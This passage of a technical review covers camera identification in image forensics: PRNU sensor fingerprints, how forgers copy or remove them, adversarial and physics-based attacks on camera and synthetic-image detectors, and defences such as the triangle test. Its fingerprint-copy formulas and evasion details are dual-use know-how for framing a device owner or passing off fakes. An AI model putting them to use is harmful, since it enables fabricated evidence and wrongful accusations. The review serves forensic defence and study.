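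However, the copy has its own traces. When Mandelli and colleagues processed 1,000 photographs of faces, a synthetic-image detector labelled the large majority of the copies as synthetic. That could help someone who wants investigators to dismiss photographs of a real crime as computer-generated. It would be a serious drawback for a photojournalist trying to hide which camera took a picture, since readers might no longer believe the picture.

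Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ISPCloak*, simulate the camera instead of training a network to imitate its output. They point out that noise in a real photograph grows stronger with brightness, because light reaches the sensor as a random stream of photons, while the noise in AI-generated images is about equally strong everywhere. Their method works in four steps:

1. Remove some of the image's fine artefacts with a denoising network.
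2. Convert the image back to an estimate of raw sensor data.
3. Add noise that follows the physics of a sensor, mainly in textured areas where people are less likely to notice it.
4. Run the result forward through a simulated camera pipeline.

The last step spreads the noise across neighbouring pixels and colours, as demosaicing does in a real camera. Processing an image takes tens of milliseconds and needs no gradient from any classifier. Zhao and colleagues report much higher success rates than gradient-based and diffusion-based attacks, but their targets were detectors of AI-generated images. To fool such a detector, an image only has to look as if some camera took it, whereas a targeted attack on camera-model identification has to reproduce the processing of one particular model.

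## Forging and removing a sensor's noise fingerprint

The noise that *ISPCloak* adds is random, so it makes a synthetic image look like a photograph without linking it to any one camera. To frame the owner of a particular phone, an attacker has to copy that phone's PRNU, the pattern of sensitivity differences that repeats in every picture its sensor takes. Investigators test for this pattern with a fixed formula instead of a trained network, so the attacker has no classifier to fool.

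### Random noise and repeating noise

Photons reach a pixel at random, so a count that averages 10,000 typically varies by about 100, or 1%, from shot to shot. The camera's electronics add further random errors when reading the pixel. Averaging 100 photographs of an evenly lit wall cuts this random noise to a tenth, but any error that is the same in every shot keeps its full size. Andrews and colleagues define a sensor's pattern noise as whatever remains after this averaging.

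Pattern noise has two main parts. Fixed pattern noise consists of differences between pixels that appear even in the dark. It depends on exposure and temperature, according to *On the Reliability of the PNU for Source Camera Identification Tasks* (Bruno, Cattaneo and Capasso, 2020). PRNU is the larger part, and it grows with the amount of light.

Random noise can hide PRNU or an adversarial perturbation at any single pixel, but hides them much less well in a sum over many pixels. In the earlier linear-classifier example, an FGSM step of 1.3 grey levels shifted the score of a small patch by 0.15. Random noise of 5 grey levels, almost four times as large, would typically shift the same score by only 0.011. By this measure, noise in a photograph gives little protection against a gradient attack.

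### Estimating a camera's fingerprint

Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, gives the usual model of a photograph:

I = I₀(1 + K) + θ.

Here I₀ is the image a perfect sensor would record, K is the PRNU and θ is all other noise. A pixel where K is 0.01 is 1% too sensitive, so it reads one grey level too high at a brightness of 100 and 0.2 too high at a brightness of 20. Completely black areas contain no PRNU. Saturated areas don't either, because every pixel in them is at its maximum.

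To estimate K, an investigator uses a denoising filter to extract each photograph's noise residual W, which is roughly KI plus random noise. Dividing W by I gives an estimate of K from one photograph, and this estimate is more accurate at pixels where the photograph is bright. The best average therefore weights each photograph by the square of its brightness at that pixel, which gives

K̂ = (W₁I₁ + W₂I₂ + …) / (I₁² + I₂² + …).

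If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in one photograph and 50 in another, the first photograph gets sixteen times as much weight in the estimate for that pixel. Kirchner reports that a handful of evenly lit photographs is usually enough to estimate the fingerprint. Ordinary scenes work less well because the filter always leaves some of the scene in the residual.

The estimate also contains patterns that many cameras share, such as those from the layout of the colour filters and the edges of JPEG blocks. Investigators reduce these patterns by subtracting the average of each row and column and then filtering out regular patterns. Any that remain can make two different cameras appear to match.

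### How a faint pattern adds up

To test a photograph, the investigator multiplies K̂ by the photograph's brightness and correlates the result with the photograph's noise residual. They repeat this with the two patterns shifted against each other. Peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) compares the highest correlation ρ with the rest:

PCE = ρ² / (average squared correlation at shifts away from the peak).

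For an unrelated photograph with n pixels, the correlations are random and typically about 1/√n in size. The PCE of a true match is therefore about nρ², which grows with the number of pixels.

Suppose PRNU changes the pixels by an RMS of 0.2 grey levels, while the rest of the residual has an RMS of 4. With a perfect fingerprint, the correlation is about 0.2/4, or 0.05. In a four-megapixel photograph, random correlations are typically 0.0005, a hundred times smaller, so the PCE is about 10,000.

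This pattern survives rounding to whole grey levels because the sensor's random noise is already present when the camera rounds. If PRNU raises a pixel by 0.2, the noisy value rounds up slightly more often, and over many pixels the average increase is still 0.2. An attacker who adds 0.2 to the pixels of a saved photograph starts from whole grey levels, so rounding removes the change.

The next table shows the results of the same formula for other versions of this photograph. The calculation assumes that the random noise is equally strong at all frequencies and that the investigator has resized or cropped the fingerprint to match.

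| Version of the photograph | Approximate PCE |
|---|---|
| Original, four megapixels | 10,000 |
| Random noise doubled | 2,500 |
| Width and height halved by averaging | 2,500 |
| JPEG removes 90% of the frequency coefficients | 1,000 |
| Cropped to 512 by 512 pixels | 660 |
| One patch of 32 by 32 pixels | 2.6 |

Raising the light sensitivity (ISO) from 100 to 400 and using a quarter of the light doubles random noise if photon noise dominates. The last row helps explain why Bondi and colleagues' network, which examined small patches, could recognise camera models but not individual cameras.

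Investigators commonly treat a PCE above 60 as a match. The threshold comes from *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009), which tested more than a million Flickr photographs from 6,896 cameras. According to Kirchner, the test linked 97.62% of photographs to the right camera, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4 in 100,000. If the residuals contained only random noise, a PCE above 60 at a single fixed alignment would occur by chance about once in 100 trillion comparisons, so most of the false alarms must have other causes, such as patterns shared between cameras or photographs posted under the wrong account. At the measured rate, comparing one picture with a million cameras would produce about 24 false matches.

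### What compression and processing do to the score

JPEG compression weakens PRNU gradually. Compression mainly removes fine detail, but PRNU is spread fairly evenly over coarse and fine detail, so part of it survives. In Chen, Xiong and colleagues' test with camera-model fingerprints, about a seventh of the PCE remained at JPEG quality 50. Chakraborty (2021) reports in *Effect of JPEG compression on Sensor-based Image Forensics* that accuracy falls considerably at low quality settings.

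Compression also affects the fingerprint itself when the reference photographs are JPEGs. *Effect of Compression on Sensor-Fingerprint Based Camera Identification* (Goljan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) shows that the investigator then has to adjust the threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate.

Misalignment hinders identification more than lost detail does. The fingerprint has one value for each pixel of the sensor, so a photograph that software has resized, warped or stitched together no longer lines up with it. An investigator can try many sizes and keep the best match, but every extra attempt raises the risk of a false match. According to Kirchner, lens correction, video stabilisation and high-dynamic-range mode, which merges several exposures, can prevent identification unless the investigator undoes the shifts. Simple photo effects can be just as harmful, as Li and Law found with a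 phone's vividness setting.

A trained network may recover some of this evidence. In *CAMPrints*, Sun, Chan and Han (2025) trained one to compare camera noise before and after editing. They tested it on 36 cameras and more than 4,000 images, with over 40 kinds of processing. Its average area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a true pair scores higher than a false one, was 0.92. Random guessing would give 0.5.

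### Copying a fingerprint

Anyone who has enough of a person's photographs can estimate their camera's fingerprint in the same way as an investigator. In the fingerprint-copy attack, the attacker then adds it to an unrelated picture J:

J′ = round[J(1 + αK̂)].

Multiplying by J makes the pattern stronger in bright areas, as in a genuine photograph. The forgery fails the test if the strength α is too low, and matches suspiciously well if α is too high.

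In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* (2010; journal version 2011), Goljan, Fridrich and Chen carried out the attack on six Flickr pictures taken with a Canon A520, using the fingerprint of a Canon G2. They denoised each picture slightly to weaken the A520's fingerprint. They then chose α so that the forgery matched the G2's fingerprint about as well as genuine G2 photographs of similar scenes did, and saved the result at JPEG quality 90.

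Before compression, the forgeries had a PSNR of 51.0 to 52.8 dB, or an RMS change of 0.6 to 0.7 grey levels, including the denoising and the rounding to whole grey levels. This change is about half the FGSM step that Güera and colleagues preferred. Goljan and colleagues did not resize the forgeries or upload them to a platform.

The formula forges only the noise fingerprint. Goljan and colleagues point out that the picture may still have colour-interpolation traces from the wrong camera model, or a quantisation table that the framed camera never uses. Recompressing it with the right table leaves signs of double compression. An attacker can avoid some of these problems by starting with a picture from another camera of the same model as the framed one.

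Bruno and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the attack is much easier between cameras of the same model. They filtered each picture to remove its own fingerprint, then added another camera's. The attack succeeded if the picture matched the added fingerprint better than any other. With four different phones, they had to crop or resize the fingerprints to fit, and the attack succeeded in only about 5% of cases. Their table gives 28.6%, but this appears to include 200 pictures that received their own camera's fingerprint. With 20 Nikon cameras of one model, the table gives 92.3%, while the text gives over 99%.

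Even when the attack succeeded, the second-best match was almost always the camera that had taken the picture, so the filter had not removed all of the original fingerprint. What remains helps an investigator only if they have that camera or other pictures from it, and Goljan and colleagues assume that a careful attacker would destroy the camera. Bruno and colleagues photographed a test chart designed to bring out PRNU, so the original fingerprint may be harder to find in everyday pictures.

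### The triangle test

A copied fingerprint is an average of noise residuals from stolen photographs. Each residual contains the camera's PRNU, along with random noise and faint remnants of the scene from its photograph. The forgery therefore contains traces of every stolen photograph. If the owner of the framed camera still has those photographs, they can check whether the forgery resembles them more than shared PRNU would explain.

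Two genuine photographs from one camera are also slightly similar, because they share its PRNU. The triangle test, which Goljan and colleagues introduced, estimates how much similarity PRNU alone would cause. It uses three correlations:

1. The owner takes new photographs and estimates a clean fingerprint from them.
2. They correlate this fingerprint with the residual of an old photograph I and with the residual of the suspected forgery J′.
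3. They multiply the two correlations, with a correction for how the bright areas of the two pictures overlap and for errors in the fingerprint. The result is the expected correlation between the two residuals.
4. They measure the actual correlation between the residuals and compare it with the expected one.

Suppose the correlation with the fingerprint is 0.10 for image I and 0.05 for image J′. Ignoring the corrections, PRNU alone should produce a correlation of 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 between the two residuals. A measured value of 0.010 would suggest that the attacker used image I.

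Goljan and colleagues measured the normal variation with 669 G2 photographs not used in the forgeries. They set the test to wrongly flag one unused photograph in a thousand. They also tested the case where the owner has two forgeries but none of the stolen photographs. Both forgeries contain the same copied noise, so the same test can expose them. The ranges below cover the six forged pictures.

| Photographs used to estimate the fingerprint | Stolen photographs identified | Second forgeries identified |
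|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 82–99% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 63–95% |
| 100 | 20–76% | 40–85% |

Using more photographs reduces each one's contribution, which makes the test less reliable. The lowest rates came from a picture that was more than a quarter overexposed sky.

The middle column gives the share of stolen photographs that the test found. Even a low share can help the owner. If an attacker uses 100 photographs and the test finds 20% of them, the owner can point to 20. Among 2,000 unused photographs, the test would wrongly flag about two. The owner can also combine weak results. For one of the pictures, testing photographs one at a time found 48% of the 100 stolen ones. When Goljan and colleagues pooled the results for 40 candidates, about half of them stolen, they detected the theft in about 99% of trials.

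The test is laborious because the owner may have to examine every picture they have published. Attackers can also weaken it by estimating the fingerprint in a way that leaves out remnants of the scenes. Roli, Cozzolino and colleagues (2014) designed an algorithm to improve the attacker's chances against the test.

Another test works without the stolen photographs, but only if the forgery is presented as an uncompressed original. Photographs shared online are usually JPEGs, so a fingerprint estimated from them lacks most of the fine detail that compression removes. *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (2019) uses this detail as a defence, since a genuine uncompressed picture contains it and the forgery does not. Kirchner writes that attackers had no practical way to recover it if the shared photographs had a JPEG quality of about 85 or lower. Once a platform has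 compressed the disputed picture, however, a genuine photograph would lack the detail too.

### A simulation from November 2026

Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, released open software for both the copying attack and a version of the triangle test. In each of 100 trials, the software simulated two sensors of 128 by 128 pixels. It estimated camera A's fingerprint from ten images and added it to an image from camera B, with just enough strength to reach a PCE of 60. The average PSNR was 59.2 dB.

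Geradts's version of the test compares the suspected image with pairs of images from camera A, rather than with a separate clean fingerprint. For each pair, it multiplies the three correlations between the three images, and it keeps the highest product as the score. It then compares this score with the scores of 20 images from unrelated cameras. z is the score's distance from the median of those 20 scores, in units of their typical spread.

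| Rule for flagging a forgery | Forgeries detected | Innocent images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| z above 3 | 100% | 13% |
| z above about 6.9 | 100% | 5% |
| z above about 10.2 | 99% | 1% |

If z followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 3 would flag about one innocent image in 700. It actually flagged 13 of the 100 tested, because a few innocent images scored very high, one of them 16.1. Geradts therefore advises investigators to set the threshold using images they know are unrelated. The two higher thresholds are also uncertain, because with only 100 innocent images, a 1% false-alarm rate is a single image.

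The task was also easier than a real case because the innocent images all came from camera B without the added fingerprint, so the ordinary PCE test would already have cleared them. In a dispute, the investigator has to tell a forgery from a genuine photograph taken by camera A. A genuine photograph shares its PRNU with every image in the set from camera A, which raises all three correlations, so this version of the test might flag it as well. Geradts reports no scores for such photographs. Goljan and colleagues' version avoids the problem by subtracting the similarity that PRNU explains.

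Using only ten source images also favours the defender, as the results for 20, 50 and 100 photographs show. Geradts acknowledges that real images have compression traces and more varied scenes, and warns against using the thresholds in casework.

The paper does not describe rounding the forged images to whole grey levels or compressing them. At 59.2 dB, the RMS change is 0.28 grey levels. If an attacker added a random-looking pattern of that size to a saved photograph, rounding would erase the change in more than nine pixels in ten and enlarge it to a full level in most of the remaining pixels. By a rough calculation, 58% of the pattern's strength would remain. PCE depends on the square of the correlation, so it would drop from 60 to about 20, well below the threshold. Rounding would not prevent the attack, however, because the attacker could compensate by making the pattern about a quarter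 stronger, which would lower the PSNR but still be invisible.

### AI-generated pictures

The copying formula works on any picture, including one that no camera took. Geradts cites a 2025 book chapter, *Spoofing camera source attribution via PRNU transfer attacks on physical and AI-generated images*, as extending fingerprint transfer to AI-generated images. An attacker doesn't have to remove an existing sensor fingerprint from such an image, and an investigator has no original camera to find.

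Some AI-generated images match real phones even without an attack. Klier and Baier (2026), in *Boon or Bane*, compared 51 images from ChatGPT 5 and 99 from Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the fingerprints of 22 smartphones. Every comparison with a ChatGPT image scored above 60, as did 61% of those with a Firefly image.

Klier and Baier traced the false matches to an anomaly in the corner of the generated images. The matches disappeared when they cropped the images and fingerprints to the central 512 by 512 pixels. They had also searched every possible shift and kept the highest correlation, which raises the scores of unrelated images. For a crop of this size, the highest of 262,144 random correlations would typically give a PCE of about 22. Their median scores for mismatched crops were between 21.6 and 22.5, so the search alone does not explain scores above 60.

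Cropping is an easy precaution against accidental matches, although the evidence comes from a small sample and phones that were several years old. It would not stop a deliberate forger, whose copied fingerprint covers the whole picture. It also lowers the PCE of genuine photographs, because it leaves fewer pixels. Klier and Baier found that true matches remained clear after cropping, but those matches were between AI-generated images and the fingerprints of the generators that made them.

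### Removing a fingerprint

An attacker who has an estimate of their own camera's fingerprint can try to divide it out:

I′ = I / (1 + αK̂).

Geradts's software can remove a fingerprint by division as well as copy one. Division would remove the fingerprint exactly if the estimate K̂ were perfect and the photograph came straight from the sensor. Kirchner notes that the method ideally needs raw sensor data, because later processing changes how the PRNU appears in the picture. A related method searches for a change to the photograph that brings its correlation with the fingerprint below the detection threshold. It works best when the attacker knows exactly which reference photographs the investigator used.

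An attacker who has no estimate of the fingerprint has to damage the alignment between picture and sensor. Seam carving does this by deleting winding lines of unimportant pixels, which shifts the remaining pixels by varying amounts. Hiding the fingerprint takes many deletions, which can remove important parts of the picture. PatchMatch instead replaces each small area with a similar-looking one from elsewhere in the same picture. In one of Kirchner's examples, it reduced the PCE of a four-megapixel photograph from 5,617 to 32. The PSNR was 38.3 dB, an RMS change of about 3.1 grey levels, which is four to five times what Goljan and colleagues needed to plant a fingerprint.

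These methods protect a single picture better than a collection. Each treated picture keeps a small trace of the fingerprint, and an investigator can partly re-establish the link to a camera by combining many of its pictures. A photojournalist who publishes regularly would therefore have less protection than someone who leaks one image.

### Compared with attacks on neural classifiers

An attacker who copies a fingerprint needs photographs from the target camera but no access to the investigator's software. Every estimate of a camera's PRNU measures the same sensor, so the attack transfers almost automatically between PRNU detectors, unlike a perturbation computed on one neural classifier.

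An attack can still fail to transfer when it depends on one particular filter. Kirchner describes a neural network from 2018 that learns to remove PRNU from a photograph. The network was highly effective when the investigator extracted the noise with the same filter as the attacker, but much less effective when the investigator used the standard filter.

Recompression should weaken a copied fingerprint about as much as a real one, since both are the same kind of pattern. It might even help the forger by removing fine detail that a genuine original would have. The closest evidence is Goljan and colleagues' forgeries at quality 90, but a platform would compress more heavily and often resize the image too. Small gradient perturbations can't be weakened nearly as much and still work, because a camera classifier usually examines far fewer pixels than the PCE test does.

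The two kinds of attack also leave different evidence. A gradient attack on a camera-model classifier hardly affects PRNU, because the perturbation is unrelated to the sensor's pattern and only adds noise. In the four-megapixel example, an FGSM step of 1.3 grey levels would lower the PCE from about 10,000 to 9,000. Even a change of 7.2 levels, as large as PGD's in Cozzolino and colleagues' tests, would leave it above 2,000. A photograph altered to look to the classifier like another camera model's would therefore still match the phone that took it.

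Conversely, a copied fingerprint can link a picture to a particular phone while the colour interpolation still points to a different model. Learned attacks such as SpoC replace those model traces, and Geradts expects such methods to weaken the triangle test because they do not paste in an average of stolen residuals. But SpoC learns what a camera model's pictures have in common, so there is no reason to expect it to reproduce the PRNU of one person's phone. To frame that phone convincingly, an attacker would need to forge both kinds of trace without one damaging the other. The choice of identification method also matters in court, since *Using Wavelet Domain Fingerprints to Improve Source Camera Identification* notes that international courts have so far relied on PRNU evidence from traditional, non-AI methods.

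## Defences and how they were tested

Besides checking a photograph for its sensor's PRNU, an analyst can try to make the camera classifier harder to fool. They can retrain it, process photographs before classifying them, keep part of the classifier secret, or add a second network that looks for signs of an attack. Each of these defences has a known countermeasure, and most of the evidence on them comes from other kinds of classifier.

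### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set with their correct labels. If the analyst computes these images only once, on the original network, the retrained network learns to resist attacks on the original but may have new weaknesses. Barni and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the attacker will keep attacking the original network.

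Mądry and colleagues instead recompute the attacks throughout training. Their method looks for the network weights w that minimise

E[max J_w(x + δ, y)].

The maximum is over all perturbations δ that change no pixel value by more than ε, and E is the average over the training images. At each step, PGD finds a harmful δ for the current network, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ.

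For camera-model identification, Marra and colleagues trained on JPEG-compressed photographs. This method is related to adversarial training, but it prepares a network for compression rather than for an attack. Yao tested adversarial training itself on a classifier that distinguishes real photographs from the output of two image generators. The table gives the lowest success rate among four targeted attacks on each version of the classifier.

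| Version of the classifier | Accuracy without attack | Attack success, changes up to 2 grey levels | Attack success, changes up to 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.7% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary retraining | 86.9% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial retraining | 82.1% | 90.0% | 100% |

Adversarial retraining resulted in accuracy almost five percentage points lower than ordinary retraining. It made the small attacks slightly less successful, but the larger ones still always worked.

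Adversarial training could reduce accuracy more for camera classifiers than for other image classifiers. If photographs from two cameras differ only by a pattern of 1.3 grey levels, a network that ignores every change of up to 1.3 levels cannot distinguish them. Adversarial training can therefore protect a camera classifier only where the pattern that identifies the camera is stronger than the perturbation.

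Attackers can also use adversarial training to make their perturbations transfer to other networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested this on general image classifiers. An adversarially trained DenseNet-201 was 64.1% accurate without an attack and 46.6% accurate under perturbations computed on an ordinary DenseNet-121. When the attacker's DenseNet-121 was adversarially trained too, accuracy dropped to 6.9%. Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks also did more damage to ordinary networks than those computed on ordinary networks in 27 of 32 combinations of attacker's and target network.

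### Compressing or denoising first

An analyst can recompress or denoise every photograph before classifying it, to try to remove any perturbation. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) calls lossy compression an intrinsic defence, but says it also removes useful forensic traces. The paper describes an FGSM attack on faces in manipulated videos that reduced a detector's accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. Compressing the videos made the attack less effective.

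The accuracy lost to compression depends on the detector. On deepfake videos, heavy compression reduced the accuracy of a detector with hand-designed features from 99.0% to 65.6%, but it reduced a very deep network's accuracy only from 99.6% to 94.3%.

Camera traces are more fragile. In Chen, Xiong and colleagues' tests, ResNet50 correctly classified little more than half of unattacked photographs after JPEG compression at quality 30. An analyst who compresses every photograph would also have to train the classifier on compressed ones.

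An analyst needs a compression setting that removes the perturbation but keeps the camera trace, and there may not be one. Compression that erases a checkerboard perturbation from a smooth area would also erase a camera trace with the same pattern and strength.

An attacker who expects the analyst to compress images as a defence can optimise the perturbation through a differentiable version of JPEG, as Shin and Song did against an object classifier. Compression could even help an attacker who uses a method like that of Zou and colleagues, which produces images that fool a classifier only after processing.

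### Keeping part of the classifier secret

An attacker can compute the exact gradient only for a classifier they know exactly. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) therefore use a secret key to select a random subset from hundreds or thousands of statistical features, and train the classifier only on that subset. They assume that the attacker knows everything except the subset and cannot submit images to the classifier.

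A simplified version of their analysis shows how this helps. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 in altered images and −1 in unaltered ones. A classifier labels an image "altered" if the average of its features is above zero. To fool a classifier that uses all 1,000 features, the attacker only has to lower each one by about 1, which brings the average to zero. The average of ten secret features is then equally likely to be above or below zero, so a classifier using only those ten still detects about half of the attacked images.

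To fool the ten-feature classifier 98% of the time, the attacker would have to lower every feature by about 1.63. With 100 secret features, 1.19 would be enough. Using fewer features forces the attacker to make a larger change, but it also gives the analyst less evidence. Ten features are enough in this example, where the classifier gets fewer than one unattacked image in a thousand wrong, but real forensic features are often weaker.

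In *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to neural networks. They kept the convolutional layers of a manipulation detector, which produced 1,728 features for each patch, and retrained the final layers on a random subset of those features. They then tested the retrained detector with attacks that had been computed on the original network and had fooled it at least 98% of the time. The table shows the results for detecting resized images.

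| Features used | Accuracy without attack | Detected after repeated FGSM | Detected after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,728 | 98.0% | 0.6% | 31.5% |
| 200 | 97.8% | 13.7% | 31.0% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 55.7% | 68.0% |

With ten features, the detector lost three percentage points of accuracy on unattacked patches and still missed 44% of those attacked with FGSM. The loss of accuracy was much larger for a deeper network, which reached only 78.6% on unattacked patches with ten features.

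These attacks were also weak. They often changed the image so little (PSNR above 60 dB) that rounding to whole grey levels could erase much of the change. The stronger attacks in *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020), which push the image well past the decision boundary, can defeat even randomised detectors that use few features.

Barni and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know about the random selection. An attacker who knew about it could train detectors on many random subsets and compute a perturbation that fools most of them.

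### Detecting attacked images

An analyst can train a second network to detect attacked photographs and exclude them from classification, instead of making the camera classifier more robust. The second network can check for the noise that an attack adds, or for unusual activity inside the classifier. The triangle test similarly detects copied sensor fingerprints.

An attacker who has both networks can fool them together. If D(x′) is the second network's probability that image x′ has been attacked, the attacker maximises

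J(x′, y) − λD(x′).

The first term rises as the camera classifier moves away from the correct answer, the second penalises images that look attacked, and λ sets the balance between them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a 2017 study cited in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026), bypassed ten detection methods.

The analyst can then train a new detector on the new attack, and Barni and colleagues warn that this cycle may never end. They suggest using game theory to find the point where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. Researchers have applied this approach to videos with deleted frames. The attacker chooses how strongly to hide the deletion, knowing that a stronger attack leaves more traces of its own. The analyst sets the thresholds of two detectors, one for the deletion and one for the attack. Solving the game gives the detection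 rate that the analyst can expect even against a well-informed attacker.

### The DARPA exercise

Stamm described a DARPA hackathon in which research teams tried to detect synthetic images while Stamm's group at Drexel University attacked their detectors. The hackathon did not involve camera identification. In two rounds, the group used a generator that adds the traces of real photographs to synthetic images. The table shows the share of attacked images that two of the teams detected when thresholds were set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine photographs.

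| Round | Attack | What the attackers had | Defences | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trace-writing network | No access to the detectors | No | 44.8% | 58.2% |
| 2 | Trace-writing network | The detectors' outputs for about 2,000 images | No | 12.4% | 43.9% |
| 3 | PGD | Black-box access | Yes | 99.6% | 92.8% |

The jump in the third round does not show how well the defences worked, because the attack changed at the same time. PGD's noise may be easier to detect than imitated camera traces, and the teams had also received about 5,000 attacked images to train on. Stamm gives no detection rate for PGD without defences or for the trace-writing network with them, either of which would have allowed a fairer comparison.

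The first two rounds are easier to compare because the attackers used the same kind of attack in both but had more information in the second. Team 1's detection rate fell to 12.4%, barely above the 10% it would have reached by flagging images at random. This suggests that letting outsiders see a detector's outputs can make the detector much less effective.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

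When an attacker does not know about a defence, the test measures only whether perturbations made for the undefended classifier also fool the defended one. In image forensics, perturbations often fail to transfer between classifiers anyway, so almost any change to the classifier can look like a defence.

In the random-feature experiments, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues retrained the final layers of a median-filter detector on all 1,728 features, keeping nothing secret. The retrained detector detected 81.9% of patches attacked with PGD, an attack that had fooled the original network almost every time. With ten secret features, it did no better, at 80.6%. Zhao and Stamm also saw attacks fail when the analyst's network differed only in having a longer list of classes.

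A useful test compares the defended network with one retrained in the same way but without the defence, which shows how much of the protection comes from retraining alone. It also includes an attacker who targets the complete system. If the defence uses compression, this attacker replaces rounding with a smooth approximation. If it uses random features, the attacker averages the gradient over many possible keys.

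Some defences look strong only because they leave the attacker without a usable gradient, as ordinary JPEG rounding does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) studies this problem. To break such a defence, the attacker may only need a better way to estimate the gradient.

Even a well-designed test cannot prove that a defence works, because an untried attack may still succeed. Yao therefore treats the measured gap between genuine and attacked images as an upper limit on the true gap. A negative limit shows that the classifier has failed, but a positive one does not show whether it would withstand other attacks.

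### Combining independent evidence

A perturbation that changes a camera classifier's output usually leaves the sensor's PRNU in place, so checking the output against the PRNU can expose the attack. This works because the two methods use physically different traces. Combining several networks that use the same features gives much less protection.

*Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on six detectors of synthetic or edited images, made without access to any of them. All six used CLIP, a public network that links images with text, or a variant of it. The attack moved each image's CLIP features towards descriptions such as "natural ISO noise" and away from descriptions of forgery. The detectors recognised 62.5% to 99.5% of fakes before the attack and 0.5% to 37.6% after it, with changes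 of up to eight grey levels.

Six detectors that each missed 80% of attacked images would all miss the same image only about 26% of the time if their failures were independent, but could do so 80% of the time if they all failed for the same reason. Li and colleagues report each detector's accuracy separately, and only two of the six shared a benchmark, so their results do not show how often all six would fail together. Even so, an analyst should not count agreement between such detectors as six separate pieces of evidence.

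Combining different kinds of evidence inside one network may not help much either. The video-forgery detector in *CAM-VFD* uses three kinds, including the video's appearance. A PGD attack on appearance alone reduced accuracy to 79.43%, almost as low as an attack on all three (77.68%). The two unattacked sources were evidently not enough to correct the misleading one. Reporting a separate result for each source would at least let an analyst notice the disagreement.

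Recompression makes independent checks harder, because it weakens several kinds of trace together, so several methods can fail at once without any attack.

### A limit on what pixels can show

Yao asks how well any possible classifier, whatever its design or training, could identify an image's origin from its pixels if an attacker can edit the image first. The analysis assumes that images from the true source and the target source each follow a fixed probability distribution, and that the attacker is limited to a defined set of edits. It leaves out metadata, digital signatures and watermarks.

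A classifier is useful if it accepts genuine target images more often than edited images from the true source. Yao proves that the largest gap any classifier can guarantee is

Δ = min TV(P, Q),

where P is the distribution of target images, and the minimum is over every distribution Q that the attacker can produce by editing source images. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between the two probabilities of each possible image. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

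Suppose the only difference between two cameras is the strength of one trace. The trace is weak, medium or strong in 10%, 20% and 70% of the target camera's photographs, and in 70%, 20% and 10% of the source camera's. Without an attack, Δ is 0.6. If the attacker can strengthen the trace by one level, 30% of the source photographs can have a strong trace, and Δ falls to 0.4. The best classifier accepts only strong traces, so it accepts 70% of genuine photographs and 30% of forgeries. If the attacker can strengthen the trace by two levels, they can match the target distribution exactly, so Δ is zero and no classifier can guarantee that it will accept a larger share of genuine photographs than of forgeries.

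The limit applies to every defence above that decides from pixels alone, including adversarial training, secret features and detectors of attacked images. A defender cannot raise it by compressing every photograph before classification, because the best possible classifier could already include that step. Compression by a platform can only lower the limit or leave it unchanged, because it may make different images identical.

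Nobody knows the value of Δ for real camera models. Yao checked the formula on artificial images of six binary pixels and ran the realistic experiments on photographs and AI-generated images, rather than on photographs from different cameras. A high Δ would mean only that a good classifier is possible, not that an existing one is safe.

Yao's results also suggest restricting what outsiders can learn about the classifier. With changes of up to eight grey levels, attacks on three detectors succeeded at least 91% of the time when the detectors returned scores. When the detectors returned only a yes or no and had the option of returning no answer, the success rate fell to between 0% and 9%.

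Keeping part of the classifier secret slows the attacker's search but does not change Δ. Suppose any one edited image would fool the classifier under at most a share ρ of the possible secret keys. After q queries with M possible replies each, the attacker's chance of success is at most

M^q × ρ.

If ρ is 0.1% and the classifier answers only yes or no, the limit is 3.2% after five queries, but after ten it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. In the resizing test with ten secret features, FGSM succeeded 44% of the time without any queries. With ρ at least that high, the limit would exceed 100% after two queries.

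### What an examiner can report

Marra (2017) notes in *Source identification in image forensics* that proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular camera took a photograph can affect a court's decision. Nowroozi, Dehghantanha and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* that weaknesses in machine-learning methods could lead to wrongful convictions and inadmissible evidence. An examiner therefore has to explain what a classifier's result means for the photograph in question, not just how accurate the classifier is in general.

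If a photograph came from a social network, the relevant accuracy is that for unattacked copies from the same network. Quoting the accuracy on originals for a Facebook picture would be seriously misleading, since Hadwiger and Riess's best general-purpose classifier was almost twice as accurate on originals as on Facebook copies. If the photograph's history is unknown, the examiner can test a range of plausible JPEG qualities and sizes and report how much the accuracy varies.

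High classifier confidence cannot rule out an attack, since Güera and colleagues' network still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. The predicted camera model also does not prove which camera model took the photograph, because a classifier that cannot abstain has to choose from those it was trained on.

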